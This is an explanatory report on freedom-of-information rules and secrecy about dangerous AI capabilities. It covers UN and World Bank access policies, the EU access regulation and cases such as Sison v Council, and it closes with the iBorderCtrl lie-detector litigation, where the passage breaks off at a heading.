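# Public access to documents and secrecy about hazardous AI capabilities in international bodies

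## The right to see documents and the reasons to keep AI work secret

A right of access to documents, also called freedom of information, lets any member of the public ask a public body for records it holds. The body must release them or give a legal ground for refusing. By 2017 more than a hundred countries had laws or policies granting this right, and most of them made exceptions for national security.

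Research on dangerous AI capabilities easily fits those exceptions. A model that can find and exploit flaws in computer systems is useful to both defenders and attackers, so a body that builds or tests such models has good reasons to keep some files closed. It may also have bad reasons, such as avoiding embarrassment, and an outsider who is refused on security grounds usually cannot tell what the real reason is.

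The difficulty would be greatest if several states ran a single international developer that alone had permission to build the most capable AI. Such a body has been proposed, and the idea has precedents going back to 1946, but none exists as of December 2026. Its most important work would be secret, and outsiders would have no competing laboratory to compare it with. They would depend heavily on its rules for releasing documents to learn about it, and most international organisations have weak rules or none.

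### Asking for a document and waiting for one

The fullest survey of those rules is *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (Kaye, 2017), which David Kaye wrote as UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert who reports to UN bodies. It traces the right to see documents to Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information". The Human Rights Committee, which interprets the Covenant, reads this as covering records that public bodies hold, whatever their form, source or date. The Committee expects states to publish information of public interest without waiting for requests, answer requests promptly under clear rules, keep fees low, give reasons for refusals and provide appeals.

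The second set of duties separates a right of access from voluntary publication. The UN publishes a great deal, including resolutions, committee decisions and webcasts of meetings, and Kaye credits it for this, but the UN chooses what to publish. Kaye found no formal process for members of the public to request anything else, and apparently no duty on officials to explain a refusal. This means that nobody tests the UN's reasons for secrecy, even when they are good.

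Kaye's example is the cholera outbreak in Haiti, for which the UN refused to acknowledge responsibility. Another UN rapporteur was examining the refusal in 2016. Several sources suggested to the rapporteur that the UN's lawyers had at first taken a rather different view. The rapporteur could not confirm this because the UN had made none of the legal analyses public.

A legal right does not guarantee an answer. *Global Comparative Testing of Responses to Requests for Information* (Mendel and Vagliano, 2025) reports on 146 requests that volunteers filed in 76 states. Of these, 38% received no substantive reply and 54% produced at least some information. Still, every national access law provides some form of appeal, so a requester whom an agency ignores has a next step, unlike someone who writes to an organisation with no access policy.

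### Why most international organisations have no access law

Part of the explanation is legal. National access laws bind national authorities, and lawyers often argue that human rights treaties do not bind international organisations in the way they bind states. The European Union's legislature passed a binding access regulation in 2001, but most international organisations have no comparable legislature, so their member states have to act together to create a binding rule. When the news agency Inter Press Service (IPS) asked about a freedom of information act for the UN, a spokesman replied that this "would be an issue for member states", according to IPS's *UN Shaky on Protection of Journalists and Right to Information* (2016). Seven years later the proposal had made no progress, which IPS's *A Proposal for a UN Freedom of Information Act Never Got Off the Ground* (2023) attributes largely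 to inaction by the General Assembly.

Some defenders of the status quo argue that international organisations must be able to withhold any information their member governments give them. Kaye rejects this as a blanket rule because it would create a large loophole. That loophole would matter a lot for an AI body, because it would probably get much of its sensitive material from governments and companies.

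International organisations also face little pressure to be open. Few reporters cover them full-time, and Kaye thinks officials feel little need to release information as a result. Access policies are common among international lenders, which campaigners watch closely and whose member states want to know where their money goes. This gives Kaye's explanation some support.

Kaye sees "no principled reason" why international organisations should have different access policies from states. Of the sixteen bodies that answered his call for submissions, he counted ten with formal policies, two drafting one, one relying on an assortment of other rules and three with no policy at all. Dozens never replied, including the UN Secretariat, so the sample probably overstates how common such policies are across the system.

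Little had changed by July 2023. *Most UN Agencies Lack Access to Information Policies, Survey Finds* (IPS, 2023) describes a survey of 27 UN bodies by the group Eye on Global Transparency. The survey found that 13 had access policies and 14, still including the Secretariat, did not. The Secretariat's top communications official had spoken in 2018 of wanting a "rigorous" policy, but a year later the Secretariat said it had no such plans. The UN Industrial Development Organization adopted a policy in 2021 but did not disclose it until the surveyors contacted it a year and a half later. UN Women was drafting a policy at the time of the survey, and some bodies may have acted since.

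### The World Bank's alternative

An international organisation can go much further, as the World Bank has done. Before 2010, the Bank kept a list of the documents it would disclose. Under a policy in force since 1 July 2010, it discloses everything in its possession except what falls under ten listed exceptions (World Bank, 2010). The Bank therefore now needs a ground for withholding a document, whereas before it could withhold any document that wasn't on the list.

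Three of the exceptions would matter to any body doing hazardous research:

- **Safety.** The Bank withholds anything that would probably put people's lives or health, or the environment, in danger if it came out.
- **Confidence.** It withholds what a member country or third party gave it in confidence, unless the provider agrees to release. Security agencies apply a similar rule, originator consent, to classified documents.
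- **Deliberation.** It withholds drafts, internal memoranda and transcripts of board meetings, on the argument that people need room to debate candidly before they reach a consensus.

A requester who appeals a Bank decision can argue that the public interest outweighs the exception for deliberation, but cannot make that argument against the exceptions for safety or confidence. The Bank releases board transcripts after ten years unless they contain information from the permanently closed categories, and it never declassifies safety information.

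A requester can, however, dispute whether the safety exception applies. That appeal goes to an internal committee and then to a board of three outside experts, whose decision is final. At least one such appeal has succeeded. The website FreedomInfo.org asked for the letters other people had sent in October 2013 requesting information from the Bank, and the Bank refused, partly on the ground that disclosure might endanger someone. McIntosh (2014), writing for FreedomInfo.org, reports in *Appeals Body Says World Bank Violated Access Policy* that the outside board found the Bank had "applied an erroneous test" and should have reviewed the letters case by case and blacked out what was sensitive. The Bank then released the letters without the requesters' names.

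This is a useful precedent for AI because a body with a firm safety exception can still have to show an outsider that a particular document is dangerous. But the precedent concerned letters, and the World Bank's appeals mostly concern projects, procurement, board papers and data. The Bank's *AIC Decisions on Appeals*, which lists its internal committee's rulings from August 2010 to May 2026, has 102 entries, and none of the titles suggests a dispute about dangerous technology. People also seldom use the procedure now. The list has thirteen decisions for 2016 and one for 2025. The Bank may be refusing fewer requests, or fewer people may be appealing.

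The two-stage appeals system is still in place, but it has gaps. According to the World Bank's *Appeals* page, the outside experts cannot hear public-interest appeals or cases where the Bank uses its reserved power to withhold something it would normally disclose, and nobody can appeal a decision of the Board of Executive Directors. These rules are also only policy, which the Bank wrote and can revise. A dispute at its sister organisation, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), shows why that matters. Campaigners there sought a report on a sexual abuse case, and the board refused, citing attorney-client privilege among other exceptions. Devex's *Pressure mounts on IFC to release report on Bridge sexual abuse case* reports that the IFC published changes to its access policy days before the campaigners filed their final appeal. They feared the changes would block the appeal, but it did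 reach an outside panel.

### Three kinds of information

"AI secrets" is too broad a category to argue about. It helps to separate three kinds of information.

**Hazard detail** is information that would help someone cause harm, such as working attack code that a model wrote during a test and that exploits an unfixed software flaw. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, also count, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

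A **capability finding** is a statement of what a system can do, without the means to reproduce it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in the company's own safety framework. Readers learn something important from that statement, but it doesn't help them break into computer systems.

A **governance record** documents how a body decides and behaves: its votes, rules, budgets, approvals, dissents and incidents. The minutes of a meeting that approved a model's release, for example, are a governance record.

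The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard terms for these dangers. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the information is true, the usual remedy of correcting it does not work. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of his scheme, describes several kinds. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without detailed instructions. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to ideas or data that are already known.

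The case for secrecy is strongest for hazard detail, which is almost by definition a data hazard. Publication cannot be undone, and the public gains little from it, because people can judge whether a release was reckless without seeing the attack code if someone trustworthy has confirmed what the code does.

It is harder to decide whether to release findings about what an AI model can do. These findings can be idea hazards, because a rival who learns that something is possible knows where to spend money and can stop worrying that the effort will fail. They can also draw criminals' attention to a promising method. But hospitals and banks can learn from the same findings that they need to repair their systems, and voters and legislators can learn what the technology can do. The risk of releasing a finding depends largely on how specific it is. Saying that a model can break into well-defended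 networks reveals less than describing the type of flaw it exploits.

The hazard argument is weakest for governance records, because nobody can use a budget or a list of votes to attack a power grid. The remaining argument for secrecy is the World Bank's argument about candour. It is reasonable, but it supports delaying the records' release better than closing them permanently.

A single document often mixes all three. An incident report is a governance record, but it may describe the method of attack step by step. Redacting the dangerous passages works for many such documents, but less well for the minutes of a release decision, where the capability findings may be the whole basis for the vote. Without those findings, readers learn that the committee voted in favour but can't judge whether the decision was justified. This is largely why Kaye wants organisations to disclose the "analyses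 and assumptions" behind their decisions.

### Races, mistakes and abuse of power

Bostrom (2017) later considered AI in particular, in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*. He expects more openness to have mostly good effects in the short term, but finds the longer-term effects complicated. He worries that if developers share source code, science and possibly information about capabilities, their competitors will stay close behind in the race to develop AI. A leader with a narrow margin could lose its lead by using a safety method that causes delay or limits performance, so openness raises the chance that the winner will have skipped such methods. Openness about safety measures and goals does not have this drawback, and Bostrom considers it plausibly good both for people alive now and for future generations.

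This matches the three kinds of information fairly well. Source code is closest to hazard detail, goals and safety measures belong largely to the governance record, and information about capability could fall on either side. But Bostrom's argument depends on a race between developers. A single international developer would have no lawful competitors, so the argument would apply only to the extent that states or companies were running forbidden projects. The danger of direct misuse would be just as great.

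There are, however, three reasons for disclosure, and all of them get stronger when one body holds all the work. First, disclosure helps to correct errors. Kaye argues that policies go untested and unimproved when authorities withhold information, and a monopoly developer would have no rival laboratory to catch its mistakes. Second, people cannot consent to a risk taken on their behalf, or object to it, if they do not know about it. Third, disclosure exposes abuse of power. Kaye notes that a lack of transparency has arguably helped peacekeepers accused of sexual abuse to escape accountability, and an organisation in sole charge of the most capable AI would have far more power than those peacekeepers had.

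Kaye accepts that the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, might withhold some information about nuclear inspections, as long as it can show that secrecy is necessary and proportionate in the given case. He also wants a strong presumption in favour of releasing information about threats to health, the environment or human rights. These two positions conflict for AI, because a finding that a model could disable a hospital network is information about a threat to health and may also be a security secret. A general rule will not settle that conflict, so it matters who decides whether to release such a finding.

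### Who holds the secrets in 2026

Companies currently hold most of the secrets about hazardous AI capabilities. In 2026 Anthropic, with Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI, with GPT-6 Astra, each announced a model with dangerous cyber capabilities and restricted access to it. Telling the public about a capability while withholding the means to use it seems sensible, but both companies published their findings voluntarily. Access laws generally cover public bodies, so an outsider who doubted either company's account had no general right to request the files behind it.

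Existing international AI bodies assess or test AI but do not build it. The UN's Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 researchers, published its first assessment on 1 July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects institutes that evaluate AI systems. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants the two to work together and argues that their science must be open to scrutiny and revision. Finlay offers the International Civil Aviation Organization as a model of what governments can build jointly. That organization has a fine record on air safety, but it was one of the 14 UN bodies without an access policy in IPS's 2023 report.

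To find out how far outsiders can judge any body that keeps secrets, whether it inspects weapons or builds AI, one can ask four questions:

1. What did the body keep secret: hazard detail, capability findings or governance records?
2. Who outside the body could read it?
3. What did the body tell the public?
4. Who could overrule a refusal?

In the Haiti case, the UN withheld its lawyers' analyses, which were governance records and contained nothing hazardous. Even a UN rapporteur could not check them. The UN told the public its final legal position, but anyone who wanted the reasoning behind it had no one to appeal to.

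## Sison v Council and the security exception in EU access law

Unlike the UN, the European Union gives people a right to documents that they can enforce in court, under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001). But the regulation has a security exception, and in *Sison v Council* the EU's highest court decided that judges should conduct only a limited review when an institution relies on it. An EU body that held files on dangerous AI would probably invoke that exception first.

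### How a request works

Any EU citizen, and any person or company based in a member state, may ask for a document. Institutions may also answer requests from people elsewhere. Applicants don't have to give a reason. "Document" covers content in any medium about the institution's policies, activities or decisions, so test logs and recordings count as well as written reports. It also covers files the institution received from others.

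The regulation applies to the European Parliament, the Council (where member state governments meet) and the Commission (the EU's executive). According to its preamble, EU agencies should apply the same principles.

A request can go through three stages:

1. **Initial application.** The institution has 15 working days to release the document or refuse in writing with reasons. It can take another 15 in exceptional cases.
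2. **Confirmatory application.** An applicant who gets a refusal has 15 working days to ask the institution to reconsider. An applicant who gets no reply can also move to this stage. The institution then has the same time limits as before.
3. **Outside review.** After a second refusal, or silence, the applicant can sue in the EU courts or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates bad administration but cannot order anyone to release a document.

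Article 4 lists the grounds for refusal. Under the absolute exceptions, the institution must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, defence, international relations, economic policy or personal privacy. Balanced exceptions protect commercial interests, legal advice, and inspections and investigations, but the institution must still release the document if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A similar balanced exception protects internal decision-making, but only where disclosure would "seriously undermine" it.

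The difference can decide a case. Suppose an inspector's report shows that a laboratory stores pathogens carelessly. If the Commission withholds the report to protect the inspection, people living nearby can argue that their need to know matters more. That argument is irrelevant if the Commission withholds it on grounds of public security.

Two rules limit the exceptions. If an exception covers only part of a document, the institution must release the rest. An exception also applies only as long as the document's content justifies it, normally for at most 30 years, though institutions can withhold classified documents for longer.

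Article 9 adds special rules for "sensitive documents", which are classified as confidential, secret or top secret to protect essential interests in fields such as security and defence. Only officials authorised to read these documents may handle requests for them, and the reasons for a refusal must not reveal the secret. Most importantly, the institution cannot release a sensitive document, or even list it in its public register, without the agreement of whoever produced it (originator consent).

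Article 9 lists EU institutions and agencies, member states, other countries and international organisations as possible originators, but not companies. An AI developer that sends the Commission a report therefore has a right to be consulted about disclosure, but not the veto that a government has over its own classified files.

### A man on the terrorist list

On 28 October 2002, the Council put Jose Maria Sison on the EU's list of people whose assets must be frozen to combat terrorism. Sison had founded the Communist Party of the Philippines and lived in Utrecht. He used the access regulation to ask for the documents that had led to his listing and the names of the states that had supplied them. He asked again after each of two updates kept him on the list.

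The Council replied that the information was in reports of meetings of Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, and that these reports were classified as confidential. It refused to release any part of them, arguing that disclosure would help suspects to frustrate the authorities' work and would harm relations with other countries involved in fighting terrorism. It also refused to name the states that had supplied the information, because those states objected.

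Sison lost in the lower court in 2005 and again on appeal. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 1 February 2007* (2007) gives institutions wide discretion to decide whether disclosure would harm the interests protected by the absolute exceptions for security, defence, international relations and economic policy. Judges check only that the institution followed the procedure, gave reasons, got the facts right, did not misuse its powers and made no "manifest error of assessment". A manifest error is roughly a conclusion that the evidence makes implausible, so judges must uphold a plausible refusal even if they would have weighed the risk differently.

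The Court gave three reasons for limiting its review. First, the protected interests are sensitive and an institution must refuse access if disclosure would harm them, so the decision is delicate and the institution needs some leeway. Second, the exceptions are worded very generally. Third, the EU's lawmakers had considered narrower wording and rejected it. The Commission's draft of June 2000 would have allowed refusal only where disclosure could "significantly undermine" the protected interest, and a committee of the European Parliament proposed something similar. The Court observed that more precise wording would have allowed more judicial review.

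Because of this history, an institution must show serious harm if it withholds a document to protect the candour of its internal discussions, but not if it does so to protect public security. This is odd, because public security is the exception that no public interest in disclosure can outweigh.

Sison also argued that he needed the files to defend himself in a separate case against his listing. The Court held that this need was irrelevant, because the regulation gives rights to the public as a whole and an institution applying an absolute exception does not weigh it against other interests, including the applicant's. Parliament's committees had proposed that institutions consider an applicant's personal stake, but the lawmakers left that out too. If Sison had a right to know the accusations against him, he had to enforce it some other way. He did so five months later, when the lower court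 annulled his listing in the separate case, partly because the Council had not given him its reasons.

Sison also complained that the Council's explanations were short and formulaic. Its first refusal was two pages long. The Court accepted the brevity because a fuller account could have disclosed the information the exception was meant to protect.

The ruling on originator consent went furthest in protecting secrecy. Under a 1993 code, an institution referred applicants to a document's author, so it had to tell them who the author was. Under the 2001 regulation, the institution consults the author itself. Sison said he therefore had to ask every member state that might hold the papers. The Court accepted that identifying the right state might be practically impossible, but it still ruled that the originator of a sensitive document may keep secret its own identity as well as the document's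 content and existence. The Council did not have to examine whether a state had good grounds for objecting, so a state could in effect block disclosure without explaining why.

The lower court had also mistakenly treated the documents as coming from countries outside the EU, when they had come from member states. The Court of Justice found that this error seriously undermined the lower court's reasoning on international relations. The refusal still stood, because an institution that cites two absolute exceptions needs only one of them to hold, and the public security ground was sufficient.

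A good argument for this deference is that judges are not intelligence analysts and cannot reverse a mistaken release. But the Council was withholding the evidence for its own decision, and Sison could not tell whether the files contained sensitive intelligence or just a weak case against him. The public learned little more than that confidential reports existed and that some states had contributed to them. The courts could overrule the refusal only if the Council had made a fairly obvious mistake.

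### What limits the discretion

The duty to release the harmless parts of a document goes back to *Hautala v Council*. Heidi Hautala, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, asked for a report on arms exports, and the Council refused in order to protect international relations. The lower court annulled the refusal in 1999 because the Council had not considered releasing part of the report, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2001. But the case also helped institutions, because the lower court in Sison's case relied on it for the idea of limited review.

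Partial access does little for an applicant if the institution can say that every part is secret. The Council said this to Sison and the judges accepted it. The General Court (the present name of the lower court) was stricter in *Nouwen v Council*, decided in September 2025 and summarised in the Council of the EU's *Council Annual Report on Access to Documents* (2026). It ruled that the Council had been right to withhold limited parts of the requested documents on grounds of international relations and economic policy, but had made a manifest error in applying those exceptions to the rest and refusing to release it. So applicants can win under the Sison test, at least where public security isn't involved. The applicant in *Nouwen* has appealed.

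A second limit is that the institution must explain its refusal. In July 2009 Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, asked for a legal opinion about a planned agreement to give the United States access to European banking data. The Council refused, lost in court in 2012 and appealed. The Court of Justice's judgment in *Council v In 't Veld* (2014) covered the exceptions for international relations and legal advice, as well as partial access. According to the news report *Court ruling to boost access to EU documents*, the judges held that an institution must explain how disclosure could "specifically and actually" damage the interest it wants to protect. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical.

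The ruling worried the Council's own officials. In a leaked paper obtained by Access Info Europe (2014), which campaigns for open government, they concluded that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to show such specific harm. In 't Veld still did not get access to the passages on the content of the proposed agreement and on the EU's negotiating instructions.

*In 't Veld* and *Sison* are compatible because *In 't Veld* concerns what an institution must explain, while *Sison* concerns how closely judges examine the explanation. A refusal that merely repeats the words "public security" is open to challenge, but one that describes a specific and plausible danger will probably stand, even if the judges are not fully convinced. A body with competent lawyers can usually describe such a danger when the subject is frightening.

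Judges are less deferential when an institution has overlooked part of a request. Sea-Watch, a German group that rescues migrants at sea, asked Frontex, the EU's border agency, for files on an operation by its aircraft over the central Mediterranean in July 2021. Frontex refused access to 73 documents, mainly citing public security, and said that partial release would require too much redaction to be worthwhile. Bion reports in *EU General Court partially annuls decision by Frontex refusing request for access* that the General Court rejected most of Sea-Watch's arguments in April 2024. But the court annulled the refusal for the photographs and videos, because Frontex had not mentioned that it held photographs covered by the request and so had given no reasons for withholding them.

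This makes sense, because a court cannot defer to an assessment that the agency never made, but it only works if someone discovers the omission. The same problem arises when an institution says it does not have the requested document. Courts presume that such statements are true, but the presumption can fail. In May 2025 the General Court annulled the Commission's answer to *The New York Times* that it did not hold text messages between its president and the head of the drug company Pfizer. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the application in 2025* (2026) lists this among the year's defeats.

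An applicant who wins in court may still not get the document, because an annulment normally obliges the institution to decide the request again, and it may then refuse with better reasons. Litigation is also slow. In 't Veld's final judgment came five years after her request, and Sison's came more than four years after his.

### Who may read what the public may not

The EU courts can read a withheld document when they need to. Under the procedural rules that applied in Sison's case, judges who received such a document could not pass it to the other side. An applicant therefore has to argue about a text that only the institution and the judges have seen. Reading the document lets the judges catch a false description of it, but they still apply the limited test from *Sison*.

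The Ombudsman can inspect documents too, though classified ones take longer. In one recent case, a lawyer complained that the Council had refused access to seven documents about exchanging tax information with other countries. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in October 2025 and saw the unclassified documents in November. The member states' ambassadors had to agree before the Ombudsman could inspect the one classified document. They agreed in January 2026, and the Ombudsman inspected it on the Council's premises with Council officials in the room. The Ombudsman's staff then asked for a meeting to hear more about why the Council had refused access. The Ombudsman can say publicly whether a refusal seems justified and recommend release, but the institution may decline.

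Members of the European Parliament have a separate route to sensitive documents. The access regulation requires the Council and the Commission to inform Parliament about them under agreements between the institutions. A 2002 agreement covers the Council's sensitive files on security and defence. It gives access to Parliament's president and a committee of five members, who can ask to read documents at the Council. This agreement left gaps, and the European Parliament (2010) published a study that criticised the EU's lack of general rules on classifying sensitive documents and called for changes so that Parliament could do its job properly. A second agreement, from 2014, covers the Council's classified files outside foreign and security policy.

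These members cannot make public what they read. A member who learned from a classified file that an AI model was dangerous could question officials in a closed meeting, but could not tell voters what the file contained. To report to others on secret material, a cleared reviewer needs permission to publish at least a conclusion. Judges and the Ombudsman have that permission, but members of Parliament, the only ones voters can remove, mostly don't.

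None of these readers is likely to be a biologist or a machine learning researcher. That probably matters more for AI than it did for Sison's file. A judge can see that a legal opinion contains nothing about negotiating tactics, but may not be able to tell whether a paragraph about a model's capabilities in laboratory work would help a terrorist.

### How often institutions refuse

The Commission received 6,434 initial applications in 2025, down from 8,420 in 2021, while confirmatory applications nearly doubled, from 355 to 697. The European Commission's *Annex to the Report from the Commission on the application in 2025* (2026) counts the outcomes by document. The Council's figures come from its draft annual report.

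| Outcome in 2025 | Commission | Council |
|---|---|---|
| Documents requested, initial stage | 18,239 | 11,952 |
| Full access | 28.5% | 74.1% |
| Partial access | 48.7% | 11.8% |
| Refused | 22.8% | 14.1% |
| Documents reviewed after a confirmatory application | 1,284 | 93 |
| Refusal or earlier limits confirmed | 34.3% | 49.5% |

Asking a second time, through a confirmatory application, often leads to wider access. The Commission widened access to about two-thirds of the documents it reviewed, and the Council to about half. The Council received only 35 such applications.

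Public security is a minor ground for refusing access at the Commission, whose departments used it 1,109 times at the initial stage, or 6.1% of all uses of an exception. Privacy accounted for 54.6% and commercial interests for 13.9%. These figures count exceptions, and one document can involve several.

The Council relied on public security, alone or with other exceptions, in at least a fifth of the outright refusals in its table. Public security was the sole ground for only 23 of them, or 1.4%, but most refusals cite several exceptions together, and 331 of those relied mainly on public security combined with international relations.

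Both sets of figures also leave out requests that people never made because they did not know a document existed. In 2025 the Council listed 391 classified documents in its public register and issued another 1,008 that it did not list. The General Court ruled in October 2025, in a case brought by the campaigner Emilio De Capitani, that the right of access does not include a right to have documents published in the register.

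Outside review of the European Commission's access decisions had mixed results. The Ombudsman closed 104 complaints about access to Commission documents and found maladministration in eight. The General Court gave six judgments in access cases against the Commission and annulled at least part of the decision in five. This does not mean that most refusals are unlawful, because people who pursue a case to judgment may have unusually strong cases. The Commission does not break these results down by exception, so they are little help in judging how security refusals fare.

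### A request for a biological evaluation

No EU court has ruled on a request for a classified evaluation of an AI model, but the articles and cases above suggest how a court would rule. Suppose the Commission tests whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and classifies its evaluation as secret. The file includes a classified report from a government laboratory outside the EU, which ran some of the tests. A journalist in Lisbon asks for the whole file.

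The hazard detail, which includes the test questions, the model's best answers and the laboratory steps on which the model gave useful help, is the easiest part to withhold. The Commission would cite public security and explain that these pages could help an attacker, and it would be right to refuse access. This risk is specific and foreseeable, so the explanation would meet the *In 't Veld* standard, and a court would be unlikely to find a manifest error.

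The capability finding is a harder case. Suppose it is one sentence stating that the model gave untrained people substantial help with a dangerous task, with no description of the method. The journalist could argue that the sentence helps nobody build anything and that any harm is hypothetical. This argument would be stronger if the developer had already published a similar result. The Commission could reply that malicious people would learn from the sentence which model to use. That reply is plausible, which is probably enough under *Sison*.

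The journalist would also want to argue that health agencies and legislators need to know. Article 4(1)(a) excludes that argument, because it requires the Commission to consider how disclosure might damage security but not to weigh the general benefits of people knowing about the danger. A better argument would be that disclosure would itself protect public security, because hospitals and laboratories could prepare. This concerns the same interest that the exception protects, but the Commission would have wide discretion in judging it.

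The governance record covers who ordered the evaluation, what it cost, which officials approved the conclusions, who disagreed, and what the Commission did next. The journalist has the best chance of obtaining this record. The Commission could cite its internal decision-making, but it would have to show serious harm, and a strong public interest could override the exception. It might also cite the protection of investigations or the developer's commercial interests, but these too must be weighed against the public interest in disclosure. Privacy would probably justify removing the names of junior staff, and if the minutes repeat the capability finding, the Commission could black out that sentence under the absolute exception. The main risk for the journalist is a general presumption, which would let the Commission refuse a whole class of documents without examining each one.

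The foreign laboratory's report would almost certainly not be released. The Commission would need the other government's consent, and that government could refuse without giving reasons for anyone to review. It could also insist that the Commission keep the government's identity, or even the report's existence, secret.

| Part of the file | Likely ground for refusal | Can the public interest override it? | Likely result |
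|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions, answers and laboratory steps | Public security | No | Refusal |
| Finding that the model gives substantial help | Public security | No | Probably refusal, unless the reasons are vague |
| Approvals, costs, dissents and follow-up | Decision-making, investigations or commercial interests | Yes | Partial release |
| Foreign government's classified report | Originator consent | No | Refusal, perhaps without admitting that it exists |

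The journalist could make a confirmatory application and then go to the General Court, where the judges might read the evaluation themselves. If the case took as long as Sison's or In 't Veld's, newer models would have replaced the evaluated one long before the final judgment. It may be easier to wait and ask again. The exceptions apply only while a document's content justifies them, and the Commission would find it harder to argue that a one-sentence finding endangers the public once the developer has withdrawn the model.

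## iBorderCtrl: a request for files on an AI research project

Two EU courts have ruled on access to files about a disputed AI research project, though none has ruled on files about a dangerous AI model. In 2016 the EU began funding iBorderCtrl, an automated lie detector for travellers, and an activist later sued to see the project's ethics reports, legal assessments and progress reports. The funding agency had refused to release them to protect commercial interests, a ground that does not apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The judges considered how much the public needed to know while the research was still going on, and decided that it could wait for the published results.

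### A lie detector for travellers

The European Research Executive Agency (REA), which manages research grants for the European Commission, signed the grant agreement in April 2016 with a consortium that included companies and universities. The project was to run for 36 months from 1 September 2016. Bacchi (2021) reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation that it cost €4.5 million.

Travellers would answer questions in front of a webcam at home about their name, the reason for their trip, what was in their luggage and so on. Software would score their facial expressions for signs of lying, and border guards would question people with suspicious scores more closely. According to AI Regulation, a website on AI law, the tests took place in Hungary, Greece and Lithuania in 2018, though the third country may have been Latvia.

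It is doubtful whether the technology works. Patrick Breyer, the man who sued, writes on his campaign page, *iBorderCtrl*, that the only published scientific assessments came from Manchester Metropolitan University, a consortium member whose scientists had patented the technology and were selling it through a company. The Commission said in 2019 that independent experts had confirmed the project's scientific assumptions, but it would not release their evaluation.

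### What REA withheld

Breyer is a digital rights activist from Germany's Pirate Party and sat in the European Parliament for most of the case. On 5 November 2018 he asked the Commission for the files on the project's authorisation and for the documents the consortium had written since. The Commission passed his request to REA.

The General Court of the European Union's first-instance judgment, *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), lists fifteen documents from the project itself. One was already public. By January 2019 REA had released three more with parts blacked out and refused to release the other eleven. These included the ethics adviser's first report, a study of profiling and the risk of stigmatising people, a legal review, the system's design and four progress reports. REA did not respond to the request for the authorisation files.

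REA did not claim that any of this was dangerous. It argued that disclosure would harm the consortium's members in four ways:

- Competitors could predict their strategies and weak points when bidding for contracts.
- Competitors could copy their methods or gain an unfair advantage in applying for patents.
- Investors would be less likely to fund them.
- Their reputations could suffer.

The last argument is a poor reason for withholding an ethics report, because a report that would damage a reputation probably contains something the public should know. According to Breyer, REA's lawyer also told the court that democratic control of research funding was unnecessary, because research and development did not yet involve using the technology.

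### General questions and specific answers

The consortium had marked its documents confidential under the grant agreement, which protected them during the project and for four years afterwards. REA argued that it could presume such documents were commercially sensitive. In effect, it was asking for a general presumption against disclosing them.

The General Court rejected this argument because REA had examined the documents individually. It added that a confidential marking is evidence that a document is sensitive but does not justify a refusal on its own. This safeguard is important for requests about AI because a company could otherwise block access to its reports to a public body just by marking them confidential.

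After obtaining the full documents from REA, the judges separated general material from material specific to the project. According to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the protection of commercial interests covered the consortium's technical solutions and its assessments of the project's own legal and ethical implications, but not passages on general questions that would arise regardless of how the consortium designed its system.

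AI Regulation lists the refusals that the General Court annulled in December 2021. REA's other refusals stood.

| Documents | REA's decision | General Court's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation of the project | No decision | REA must decide |
| Document on the ethics adviser | Refused | REA should have given full access |
| Ethics, profiling and legal reports | Refused | REA should have given partial access |
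| Technical requirements and system design | Refused | REA should have given partial access |
| Data collection devices and two communication plans | Partly released | REA should have released more |
| Quality plan and progress reports | Refused | Refusal stands |

This is a sensible way to protect trade secrets, but it gives outsiders the less useful information. As EU Reporter (2021) explained, REA had to release general evaluations of "automated deception detection", while the examination of iBorderCtrl's own risks could stay secret. Those risks included stigmatising people and false positives, in which the software flags truthful travellers as liars. Anyone can find a general discussion of the ethics of lie detectors in a library, but only the consortium's own reports could show what it knew about this system's faults.

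The judges accepted that the public has an interest in democratic oversight of surveillance technology and in debating whether to fund it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this point in *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*. But the judges held that this public interest in disclosure did not outweigh the consortium's commercial interests. The participants had a legal duty to disseminate their results, and EU institutions and member states had a right to information about those results.

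### What came out

After the judgment, REA released many heavily redacted documents to Breyer, and he put them online. In *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research* (2023), Breyer claims they prove that everyone involved knew it would be illegal and unethical to use the lie detector. This claim should be treated with caution because Breyer brought the lawsuit and won only in part. An ethics report that lists legal obstacles doesn't show that its authors considered them impossible to overcome.

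The most embarrassing passages became public in 2021, before the judgment and without REA's consent. REA had released a communication plan with parts blacked out, and the hidden text was recovered by technical means. In it, the consortium wrote that "a statutory legal basis will be required" for using deception detection at borders. It planned to encourage legal reform by approaching members of parliament, the Commission and border authorities. It also hoped that iBorderCtrl would become the basis for applications aimed at other groups of people. In public, the Commission maintained that iBorderCtrl was a research project with no plans to pilot or deploy a working system.

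Outsiders can rarely check what a redaction is hiding, but in this case it hid a plan to influence legislation. A company might reasonably call that a commercial strategy, but voters need this kind of information. The General Court later ruled that REA should have released more of both communication plans. It still made Breyer pay part of the costs, because he had obtained and published the full version of a redacted document without waiting for the judgment.

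When Breyer asked questions in Parliament, the EU's home affairs commissioner admitted that the project had not evaluated how many people the software classified as potential liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often for certain groups. An access request could not have produced those figures, because the right of access covers only existing documents.

### The appeal

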